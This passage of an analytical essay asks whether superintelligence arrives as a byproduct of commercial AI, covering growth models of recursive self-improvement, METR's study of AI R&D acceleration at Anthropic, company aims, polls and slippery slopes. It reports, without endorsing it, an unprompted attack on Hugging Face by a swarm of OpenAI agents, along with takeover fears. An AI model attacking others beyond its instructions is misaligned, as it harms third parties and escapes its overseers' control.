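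If people do all the research, research input R rises only when the developer hires. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A slows growth to 71% of its previous rate unless R rises by 78%. A developer that wants to keep up its pace would have to hire enough people to provide that increase every time A doubles, which is another ordinary reason to automate.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing. Getting twice as much work out of each chip is then equivalent to having twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases only if λ is larger than β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7.

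These small differences compound. The table shows how long A takes to double ten times, growing about a thousandfold. Every row starts at the same growth rate, which would multiply A by about 2.7 a year if it stayed constant.

| Share of research done by AI | λ | β | Growth rate multiplies per doubling of A by | Years until A is 1,024 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 5 |
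| All | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 6 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 15 |
| None, with a fixed staff | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 62 |

In the second row, growth keeps slowing, but A still becomes a thousand times larger in 15 years. The byproduct argument is about whether superintelligence arrives, so it doesn't require λ/β to exceed 1. An intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months, does require this, at least if the amount of computing power is fixed.

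Chan and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort. They cite Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates from the history of three subfields of AI research have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. They describe the data as limited and the uncertainty as substantial, so a true value slightly below 1 would not be surprising.

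#### How people and chips weaken the loop

The rows for 90% and for half assume that research input increases with A raised to the power of the share of the work AI does. Under this assumption, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, AI has to do more than 83% of the research before growth speeds up. The assumption is fairly generous, because it lets extra AI work partly make up for slow human work. If each project has to wait for its human parts, even a small share of human work can hold up the rest, as in the earlier example of the 100-day project.

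Partial automation can speed up research a lot while the automated share is rising. If AI takes over half the research this year and three-quarters next year, progress may accelerate in both years, even though it wouldn't keep accelerating if the share stayed at either level. A developer that sees its research speeding up can't tell from that alone whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Computing power is a separate limit, because researchers need to run experiments. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing for experiments, and each experiment needs 10 units to be informative, so it can run 100. If the models it sells become ten times larger and experiments have to grow with them, it can run only 10, no matter how many AI researchers it has. According to Chan and colleagues, the few available data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments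 have to grow in this way. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more capable AI researchers might do this better.

Training also takes time. Ord calls the time needed to complete the loop once the generation time, and shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. With three-month training runs, there would be at most four generations a year. That rules out the vertical growth curve in some popular accounts, but it isn't very reassuring, since four tenfold improvements in a year would multiply to 10,000.

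### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

The best way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to randomly decide which tasks people may use it for. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried this with software developers. Early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source programmers, but METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that more recent models seem to speed programmers up. By then the method was no longer working well, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks they thought AI would speed up most. In a separate post that month, METR (2026) called its new estimate a likely lower bound for this reason. It also noted that it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

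The alternative is to ask people, which is easy but not very reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In May, METR (2026) ran its own survey, which tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value. If AI makes an unimportant task 20 times faster, people may do much more of it and correctly report enormous gains in speed, even though the extra work adds little value.

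Counting lines of code has the same problem. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 800, but each of the extra 700 is worth only a tenth as much. The engineer's daily work is then worth 1.7 times as much as before, not eight times. In July, METR (2026) inferred from Anthropic's code output that its researchers had become more than twice as productive, but warned that the figure could be too high if AI code is wordy or much of it is barely useful. METR mentioned low-stakes code worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If the extra lines were worth that little, the engineer's work would be worth 1.35 to 2.4 times as much as before.

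#### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), avoids these problems by focusing on how fast the models themselves improve. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing, AI use, and unreleased models. They took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

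According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had gained 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

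Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says 1.9 might also be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

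AI's share of the acceleration is even harder to estimate. METR guessed about 80%, again with a lot of uncertainty, and thought that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Its interviews suggested that Claude was still helping people with research more than doing it independently. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. The growth equation is another reason to doubt them. With λ = 0.6, a twelvefold increase in research input would make progress about 4.4 times as fast, well beyond the range METR considered likely.

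#### The objections about redactions and compute

The study's main weakness is that outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Several of the sceptics Ball mentions complained about the redactions or the resulting lack of rigour. Some of them, like Ball, work for Anthropic's competitors, but the complaint is fair, and METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

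METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is some evidence against the suspicion one might have, particularly in the month a company sells shares, that it is hiding evidence that its progress is less impressive than it sounds. McCandlish's explanation also fits the byproduct argument rather well, because a method of speeding up research is worth hiding from competitors only if they would want to use it.

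Ball's objection about computing matters more for interpreting the result. METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by increasing its training compute faster than before. But AI agents that write code, design experiments or produce training data also use compute, and developers have expanded this use enormously since METR's comparison period. METR's finding could therefore reflect a large increase in the amount of AI labour Anthropic bought, as well as an improvement in its quality.

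The growth equation doesn't distinguish between running more agents and making each agent more productive. With λ = 0.6, doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.2 times as much research input. Anthropic could have achieved that by running 3.2 times as many agents, by making each agent 3.2 times as productive, or by some mixture. Only the productivity gains would continue without more computing power. If most of the gain came from running more agents, progress will keep accelerating only while customers and investors pay for more chips. That would make the feedback loop weaker but even more commercial, since Anthropic would have to earn or borrow the money for each round.

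A doubled pace is also compatible with λ/β above or below 1, because it shows that research input rose but doesn't measure how much harder the next improvement will be. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues address the strength of the loop more directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Chan and colleagues cite their work for the judgement that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also cite it for the point that nobody outside the companies can see how each developer divides its research spending between people, experiments, and the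 computing that runs AI researchers. Those figures would help to show whether Anthropic's gains came from better agents or just from more of them.

### Whether research is the best use of the chips

In 2025, the economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy, and much less from research. If they are right, a developer might seem to have little commercial reason to automate its own research.

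Automating AI research can be a good investment even if it accounts for a small share of what a developer earns from AI. Suppose AI could earn a developer $100 billion from ordinary work and $5 billion from faster research. If automating the research costs $1 billion, the developer should do both. Faster research also pays off mainly by producing models that do ordinary work better. The $520 million from finishing a model four weeks early, for example, would come from customers who use the model to write software and process invoices.

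Their argument is stronger when chips are scarce, since a chip that runs a research agent can't serve a customer at the same time. Field and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about which use companies would favor. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for expecting internal use was that selling such a model would help competitors, followed by limited computing power. A startup founder, by contrast, pointed out that developers have to keep raising money and that investors want to see revenue.

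According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026, while the company was also earning more from customers than ever before. A model kept inside the company earns no direct revenue. Any return has to come through later products, so spending on it depends more on what managers and investors expect and less on current sales. A delay of a few months before release is normal, but a company that kept its best models to itself for years would need funders willing to wait that long.

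The order in which AI automates different kinds of work may matter more than the total value of that work. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be among the first to be automated, because nearly all of it happens on computers, much of it has clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. If so, developers can speed up their research before most of the economy has changed. If research proves harder to automate than accounting or customer service, developers will sell broad automation first and use the revenue to keep improving their models. This second route is slower and depends more on continued demand for better systems. Companies can follow either route without a project to build superintelligence.

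## Who says they want superintelligence, and whether the aim matters

Several companies say they have a project to build superintelligence. That alone doesn't refute the byproduct argument. But people who wanted superintelligence founded some of the companies that now sell assistants, and people who shared their hopes paid for the early research. If nobody else would have paid for it, a small number of people could have delayed everything that followed by changing their minds.

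### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI states the aim most directly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". He evidently means AI beyond human ability, since he adds that nobody knows how far past human-level intelligence it can go. Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI are now looking toward artificial superintelligence* reports an earlier post in which he wrote that OpenAI loved its existing products but was now turning to superintelligence. The Decoder reports that he marked the company's tenth anniversary by predicting that it would probably build superintelligence within another ten years.

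In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. Altman was still enthusiastic later that month, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that superintelligent AI would be "hugely positive" and that he was excited to work on it.

His 2025 post also contains much of the byproduct argument. He writes that people soon take each new ability for granted and start wondering about the next, that the singularity happens "bit by bit", and that the money AI earns has started a self-reinforcing build-up of computing infrastructure. So Altman wants superintelligence and also expects ordinary demand to drive much of the progress toward it.

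Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest case of a company that aims only at superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company planned to sell no assistants along the way, and it says its business model insulates its work from short-term commercial pressure. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) put its value at about $32 billion in July 2026, when it had no product on the market and had given no public demonstration in two years.

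Anthropic's motive is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building powerful AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The first concern is a reason to want powerful AI, but the second is only a reason to build it before someone else does. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) describes the company as racing to superintelligence to show competitors that responsible practices are possible.

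One way to separate these motives is to ask Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Zvi says another blogger, Scott Alexander, has asked for an answer to roughly that question. A developer motivated only by fear of losing a race should say yes. Zvi presumes Amodei would say no, because Amodei believes that the potential benefits are enormous and that companies can build AI safely. If Zvi is right, Anthropic would want to build powerful AI even if it had no rivals, though perhaps more slowly.

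### Weaker uses of the word

A company that says it wants superintelligence may not mean AI far beyond the best humans at most cognitive work. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter from Meta, Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone a superintelligence that helps them reach their goals, create things, have adventures and be better friends. He imagines it in glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He never says how capable it has to be, and an assistant could do most of this without outperforming anyone. But he seems to have in mind something more powerful than this product, since he opens the letter by saying that Meta's AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and he expects AI to make discoveries that people can't imagine today.

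Microsoft deliberately uses "superintelligence" in a restricted sense. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) announced a team to build systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. He defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks, so "humanist superintelligence" only partly fits his own definition. His goal is closer to Drexler's bounded services, or to the tools that Aguirre would allow.

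Medicine is Suleyman's main example. By "medical superintelligence" he means expert-level performance across all of diagnosis, along with planning and prediction in hospitals. He reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges, while human doctors reached about 20% at best, which is superhuman performance on one kind of task. Another of his examples, a companion that helps people learn, act and be productive, fits the limits less well, because it would have to be general to help anyone with anything and would need some autonomy to get things done for them.

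Suleyman also recognizes that the limits could put Microsoft at a disadvantage. He writes that less safe forms of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and operate more freely, and he calls this a collective action problem. Microsoft is an example of a well-funded developer that is partly unwilling to pursue superintelligence. It says it doesn't want the unlimited version, but its refusal can't prevent others from building it.

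Academics use the word loosely too. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, defines superintelligence as AI agents that can generally outperform humans at cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, which is closer to Chalmers's AI+ than to AI++. He also counts Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a vision of superintelligence. Whether such a country would meet the stricter definition depends on how much its members could achieve together.

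These differences matter for the byproduct argument because a company could reach its own target and stop well short of superintelligence. Of the companies above, OpenAI and SSI come closest to saying they want to go far past human ability. The others have announced aims they might meet by building better products.

Some of these statements may also have a commercial motive. SSI's page and Suleyman's essay both end by inviting talented people to apply for jobs, and a grand purpose probably attracts more researchers and investors than a promise of better office software. If so, a company can benefit from saying it wants superintelligence even if it means very little by the statement.

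### How many people don't want it

The best-known public objection to building superintelligence is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. It has since gathered 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the AI Safety Newsletter counts five Nobel laureates among them.

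The institute uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. People who hope such AI never exists could sign the statement, but so could people who want it and want proof of safety first.

A poll the institute published three days earlier separates the two groups. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel between September 29 and October 5 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It weighted the answers to match the population and reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table combines the firm's results with the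 breakdown in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
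| Expect that someone will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Expect that something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |

(The 34% is the difference between two published totals, and the firm classed most of the remaining answers on how to proceed as ambiguous.)

In this poll, 64% oppose developing superhuman AI under current conditions, but more than half of them would accept it if developers could show that it was safe. The other 30% do not want superintelligence at all. The original objection to superintelligence assumes that this view is much closer to a consensus.

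Even the 30% could be sensitive to wording. Respondents were told about enormous benefits as well as extreme risks, but also that many AI researchers think the jump from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, which may have alarmed them. "Only after confirming that it is safe" is also an easy option to choose, because few people would ask for something unsafe. The poll also predates the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds.

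The answers about benefits resemble the byproduct argument, in that many respondents want what more useful AI would bring but are uneasy about the superintelligence it could lead to. About two-thirds thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Almost half used AI tools at least weekly.

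While 64% of voters oppose development under current conditions, 67% expect it to happen anyway, so at least 31% must hold both views. These voters are in much the same position as Kahn's commuters.

The objection, though, depends less on what the average American wants than on what people with the means to build AI want. The poll is only a rough guide to this. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group the firm lists. That subgroup must have been small, and an even larger share of it supported heavily regulated development, so some members evidently supported both. Knowledge alone doesn't explain their support. Among people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored badly.

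### Employees who want to go slower

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for tools to pace AI development and did not reject superintelligence. The letter is good evidence that some of the people building these systems are worried about the speed of development, but people can want the ability to slow down and still want to build superintelligence.

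Amodei linked to the letter in September when he proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. He wrote that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". Coxon argued that competition makes it harder for companies to put safety first. Anthropic lost one researcher when he left and can hire another.

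If enough scarce researchers felt the same way, their preferences could have more effect. In a later essay that Zvi quotes, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. After a few candidates did so, he says, other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible. Researchers could presumably also punish a company for pursuing superintelligence, although companies currently seem to think the word "superintelligence" attracts researchers.

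### Who paid before there were customers

The argument that the aim mattered rests mainly on the years before AI companies had much to sell. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, when many researchers found that goal slightly embarrassing. The company still had little to sell when Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations and didn't sell access to a language model until 2020, after Microsoft had invested its first billion dollars.

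Customer demand can't explain those decisions, because nobody in 2015 could have shown an investor a sensible estimate of what people would pay for a general chatbot. Instead, the belief that AI would eventually do almost everything gave founders and donors a reason to spend money without knowing what product would result. If they had found that prospect repellent, they could have spent the money on something else, and their reluctance might have mattered far more than the public's.

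Rivalry only partly supports the byproduct argument, because the aim of building superintelligence helped create the rivalry. OpenAI was founded partly as a counterweight to Google, which already owned DeepMind. If nobody had taken superintelligence seriously enough to worry about who would get it first, there might have been at least one fewer competitor.

Kolt calls the goal of building machines as clever as people as old as the field, and quotes Alan Turing's hope in 1950 that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". Researchers pursued that goal for roughly sixty years without building anything close to a general AI system. The main changes after that were much more computing power and better methods. The aim may have been necessary for the progress since 2010, but it was not sufficient.

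### A design that came from translation

The best evidence on the other side is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google scientists pioneered it in 2017, as TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* notes. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced it, tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Google ran a popular translation service, so it had an ordinary commercial reason to want a better translator. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer a year later.

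This shows that product research can supply an essential part, even if people with larger ambitions then build on it, but it doesn't show that product research would have supplied the rest. A company that wants better translation needs a model that translates, and it can stop improving the model once customers are happy. Training a much larger model to continue any text, in the hope that it would prove useful, was a different decision. OpenAI made that decision while it was funded by people who believed in the goal.

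Google's record suggests that it would have built a general chatbot anyway, only later. It was using a transformer-based language model in its search engine by 2019 and had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021. But it didn't release a general chatbot until 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted one. Google is imperfect evidence of what happens without the aim of superintelligence, since it had owned DeepMind for years and some of its staff shared DeepMind's hopes. Still, improving search, advertising and translation gave it enough reason to keep building larger language models.

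How much later depends on why the cost of training falls. Suppose an early general model costs $100 million, and investors who care only about products will pay $5 million because they can see only a few uses for it. They wait until the cost has fallen to a twentieth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware currently contributes a factor of 1.5 a year and better algorithms a factor of 3. At those rates, the wait is two years. If enthusiasts were doing nearly all the work on algorithms and nobody replaced them, only the hardware factor would remain, and the wait would be more than seven years.

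The dollar figures are invented, but the difference between the two delays illustrates how the aim matters more if the people who held it also produced the ideas that made everything cheaper. Without the aim, the process is delayed in both cases but doesn't stop. It would stop only if product-minded investors would never have paid for a general model at any price they were likely to see. That seems unlikely given how quickly customers took to ChatGPT. Some company would probably have stumbled on a cheap version and noticed the demand.

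The aim of building superintelligence probably brought today's systems forward by several years. That matters a lot if those years would have gone into making AI safe, but it doesn't refute an argument about whether superintelligence arrives at all.

### Whether the aim still does any work

The aim of building superintelligence matters less now that customers cover most of the cost of new models at a company like Anthropic. If all its executives cared only about profit, they would still want a better programming agent next year, though they might cut research that had no product in view. The aim therefore still matters most for long, risky projects that earn nothing along the way.

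Investors do fund such leaps. Singh, citing *The Economist*, reports that 29 research laboratories founded within two years had raised a combined $23 billion, and that fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised about six times as much. The comparison is imperfect because some of Anthropic's investors may also care about superintelligence. But companies with products to sell seem to get most of the money, even when enthusiasm for superintelligence is high.

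SSI may also be finding it hard to ignore customers. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said the company would launch its first language model within days. The rumoured advance was a model that keeps learning as it reads, which customers of ordinary assistants would pay for. Much of this is gossip, and a company can sell a product without giving up its goal. But if the report is right, money that investors committed to building superintelligence is starting to fund the same kinds of steps that everyone else is taking.

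Sutskever's departure from OpenAI is also a small test of whether one influential person can slow a company down. According to Globes, he wanted to limit the company's models and keep development from going too fast, and he nearly succeeded in removing Altman over it. Investors reinstated Altman. Altman wants both profit and superintelligence, so the episode can't show which of the two the investors were backing. Sutskever's reluctance wasn't enough to slow OpenAI down, and it didn't extend to superintelligence itself, since he later started a company to build it.

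### If the aim turns out to be necessary

If the history above is misleading and the last steps to superintelligence require someone who wants it, the byproduct argument fails as stated. Building better assistants and agents, each covering its own costs, would improve AI up to a point but would not produce superintelligence.

The objection would still fail as long as some people want superintelligence and have money to pursue it. Altman and Sutskever want it and can raise the money. Chalmers's point was that a few such people could be enough, so they wouldn't need the agreement of the 30% of Americans who want nobody ever to build superhuman AI.

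However, the prediction would become more fragile, because it would depend on what a few people happen to want. Their chances of losing the aim aren't independent, since the same event could frighten all of them. Suppose six developers hold the aim, and each has a 30% chance of losing it over the next decade. If those chances were independent, the chance that all six lose it would be about 0.07%. A 10% chance of an accident bad enough to change every mind would raise that to at least 10%, more than a hundred times as high.

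The Hugging Face attack was a mild version of such an event, and it moved people less than one might expect. Amodei says two things convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly: the attack and how much AI was speeding up its own development. But he did not conclude that they should stop, and Altman was still optimistic weeks later. A worse accident might do more, but it would have to change the minds of everyone able to pay for the work, including anyone who might take over from a developer that gave up. If even one of them kept the aim, the others would have to stop that one from pursuing it.

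## Whether the sequence can be stopped partway

People who dread superintelligence can accept the next AI assistant and still prevent superintelligence by stopping some later step before anyone takes it. But by then they will have lived with all the earlier steps, and may be so used to AI and so reliant on it that they no longer try. One of those steps may instead have gone badly enough to frighten them into acting.

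### How earlier steps can make stopping harder

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has studied how one decision can lead to another that many supporters of the first never wanted. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) asked when it makes sense to oppose a choice A, which may be fine in itself, because it makes other people more likely to choose B later. In *Eleven General Thoughts About Slippery Slope Arguments*, on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he points out that A can do this in many ways, and that many of them have little to do with the gradual shifts in moral attitudes people usually think of.

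Taking one step can make the next easier to carry out. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes* uses the case of gun registration. A government that already has a list of guns and their owners would find confiscation much easier, even though someone could easily support registration and oppose confiscation.

AI developers can lower their own costs in the same way. Suppose a company would gain $300 million by letting AI agents do research unsupervised, but the software and security for this cost $1 billion. It has no reason to go ahead. But if it has already spent $900 million of that to run agents with supervision, the rest costs only $100 million, so dropping the supervision becomes profitable even though nobody at the company has changed their mind.

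Other mechanisms do change people's minds. Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people often assume the reasons behind an existing rule are probably sound, and then accept further proposals that rest on the same reasons. Someone whose bank lets an AI agent move money may likewise conclude that experts have found such agents trustworthy, even though the bank may be using them only because they are cheap.

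An early step can also make a later one look less extreme. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*, the options are initially no handgun ban, a ban on small, cheap handguns, and a total handgun ban. Once the narrow ban is law, people compare it with a total handgun ban and a ban on all firearms, so the total handgun ban becomes the middle option. Similarly, an agent that works unsupervised for a week looks extreme compared with a chatbot but moderate compared with an AI system that runs the whole laboratory.

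Volokh's mechanisms make B more likely, though not certain, so people who fear B have a reason to oppose A. With AI, the danger is several steps away, and opposing A means opposing products they find useful, which few people seem willing to do.

#### Economic and political dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper way people could lose the ability to stop the sequence. Its starting point is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Those in power therefore have a reason to keep people reasonably content, because people can strike, emigrate or refuse to serve.

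If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and these threats lose their force. This can happen through a series of sensible decisions by employers and ministries to replace people, without any machine seizing power. The losses can also reinforce each other. Businesses that rely on AI can use their profits to influence laws, and laws that favour AI help them grow.

As automation spreads, halting AI would cost more, and the people who wanted to halt it would have less influence. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 5% from taxes on AI companies, and automation changes those shares to 20% and 45%. A halt would then threaten nine times as large a share of revenue, and wage earners would contribute only a third of the share they did before.

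This argument may underrate formal rights. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote. The argument also describes a later stage than the present one. In 2026, only 37% of companies in McKinsey's survey reported any effect of AI on their earnings, so most businesses could probably still manage without it.

Savers may become dependent on AI companies before employers do. According to Tech Trenches, the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes on November 30, 2026. Funds that track those indexes then have to buy the stock, so many people with a pension in such a fund will own a little of Anthropic, whatever they think of superintelligence.

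### How an accident or a clear line can make it easier

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. The incidents also prompted the employees' letter asking for tools to pace AI development, which more than 1,100 people signed.

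The attack also helped persuade Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that slowing down had become worthwhile. He wrote in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right about both, the case for stopping gets stronger as AI improves, which counteracts the slippery slope.

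An accident can also make a developer bear more of the risk. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company, the attack exposed OpenAI to investigations and distrust while it was preparing to sell shares. A pause might have been worthwhile for commercial reasons alone, but a pause made for those reasons would last only until the company had fixed the fault or reassured its customers.

A visible line can help even without an accident. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoking example, every cigarette carries the same risk as the last, so the smoker has no particular reason to stop at one rather than the next. A line gives everyone the same place to stop, even if it is slightly arbitrary. For example, driving at 51 kilometres an hour is little different from driving at 50, but drivers and police can both see the posted speed limit.

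Such a line is hard to find in AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a spectrum from AI writing code to filter data, which companies have used for years, to AI building its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He calls the far end "full" recursive self-improvement and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. Most of what developers do falls in between.

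On the same day, November 30, OpenAI proposed limits based on AI capability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants to limit how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people, and wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity is better.

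Anyone could check a model's perplexity if all developers tested their models on the same unseen text. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they are, for instance if one had far more training as an agent. OpenAI accepts that other tests would be needed alongside perplexity, and it has not yet proposed a figure for any threshold.

#### A slippery slope towards stopping

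Volokh's mechanisms work in either direction, so an early stop can make a later one cheaper. A government that wanted to halt dangerous training runs would first have to know where they were, who was running them and what the models could do. Registers of large runs and inspectors inside the companies would supply that information, much as a gun registry would for confiscation. (People who fear a ban on advanced AI could oppose such registers for the same reason that some gun owners oppose theirs.)

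The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues similarly in a lecture series that he and Wiblin introduce. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow much more sharply later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he stresses that any such number is subjective.

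### Why nobody has cloned a person

Human reproductive cloning is perhaps the best historical example of people stopping just before an endpoint they disliked. In 1996 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, the first clone of an adult mammal. They were not trying to clone people. Their partner company, PPL Therapeutics, wanted farm animals that would produce medicines in their milk.

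Cloning later offered other rewards. Breeders paid to clone prize cattle and polo ponies, and pet owners paid tens of thousands of dollars to clone their dogs. Medical researchers wanted stem cells that matched individual patients, and in 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced that it had cloned monkeys using much the same method that had produced Dolly.

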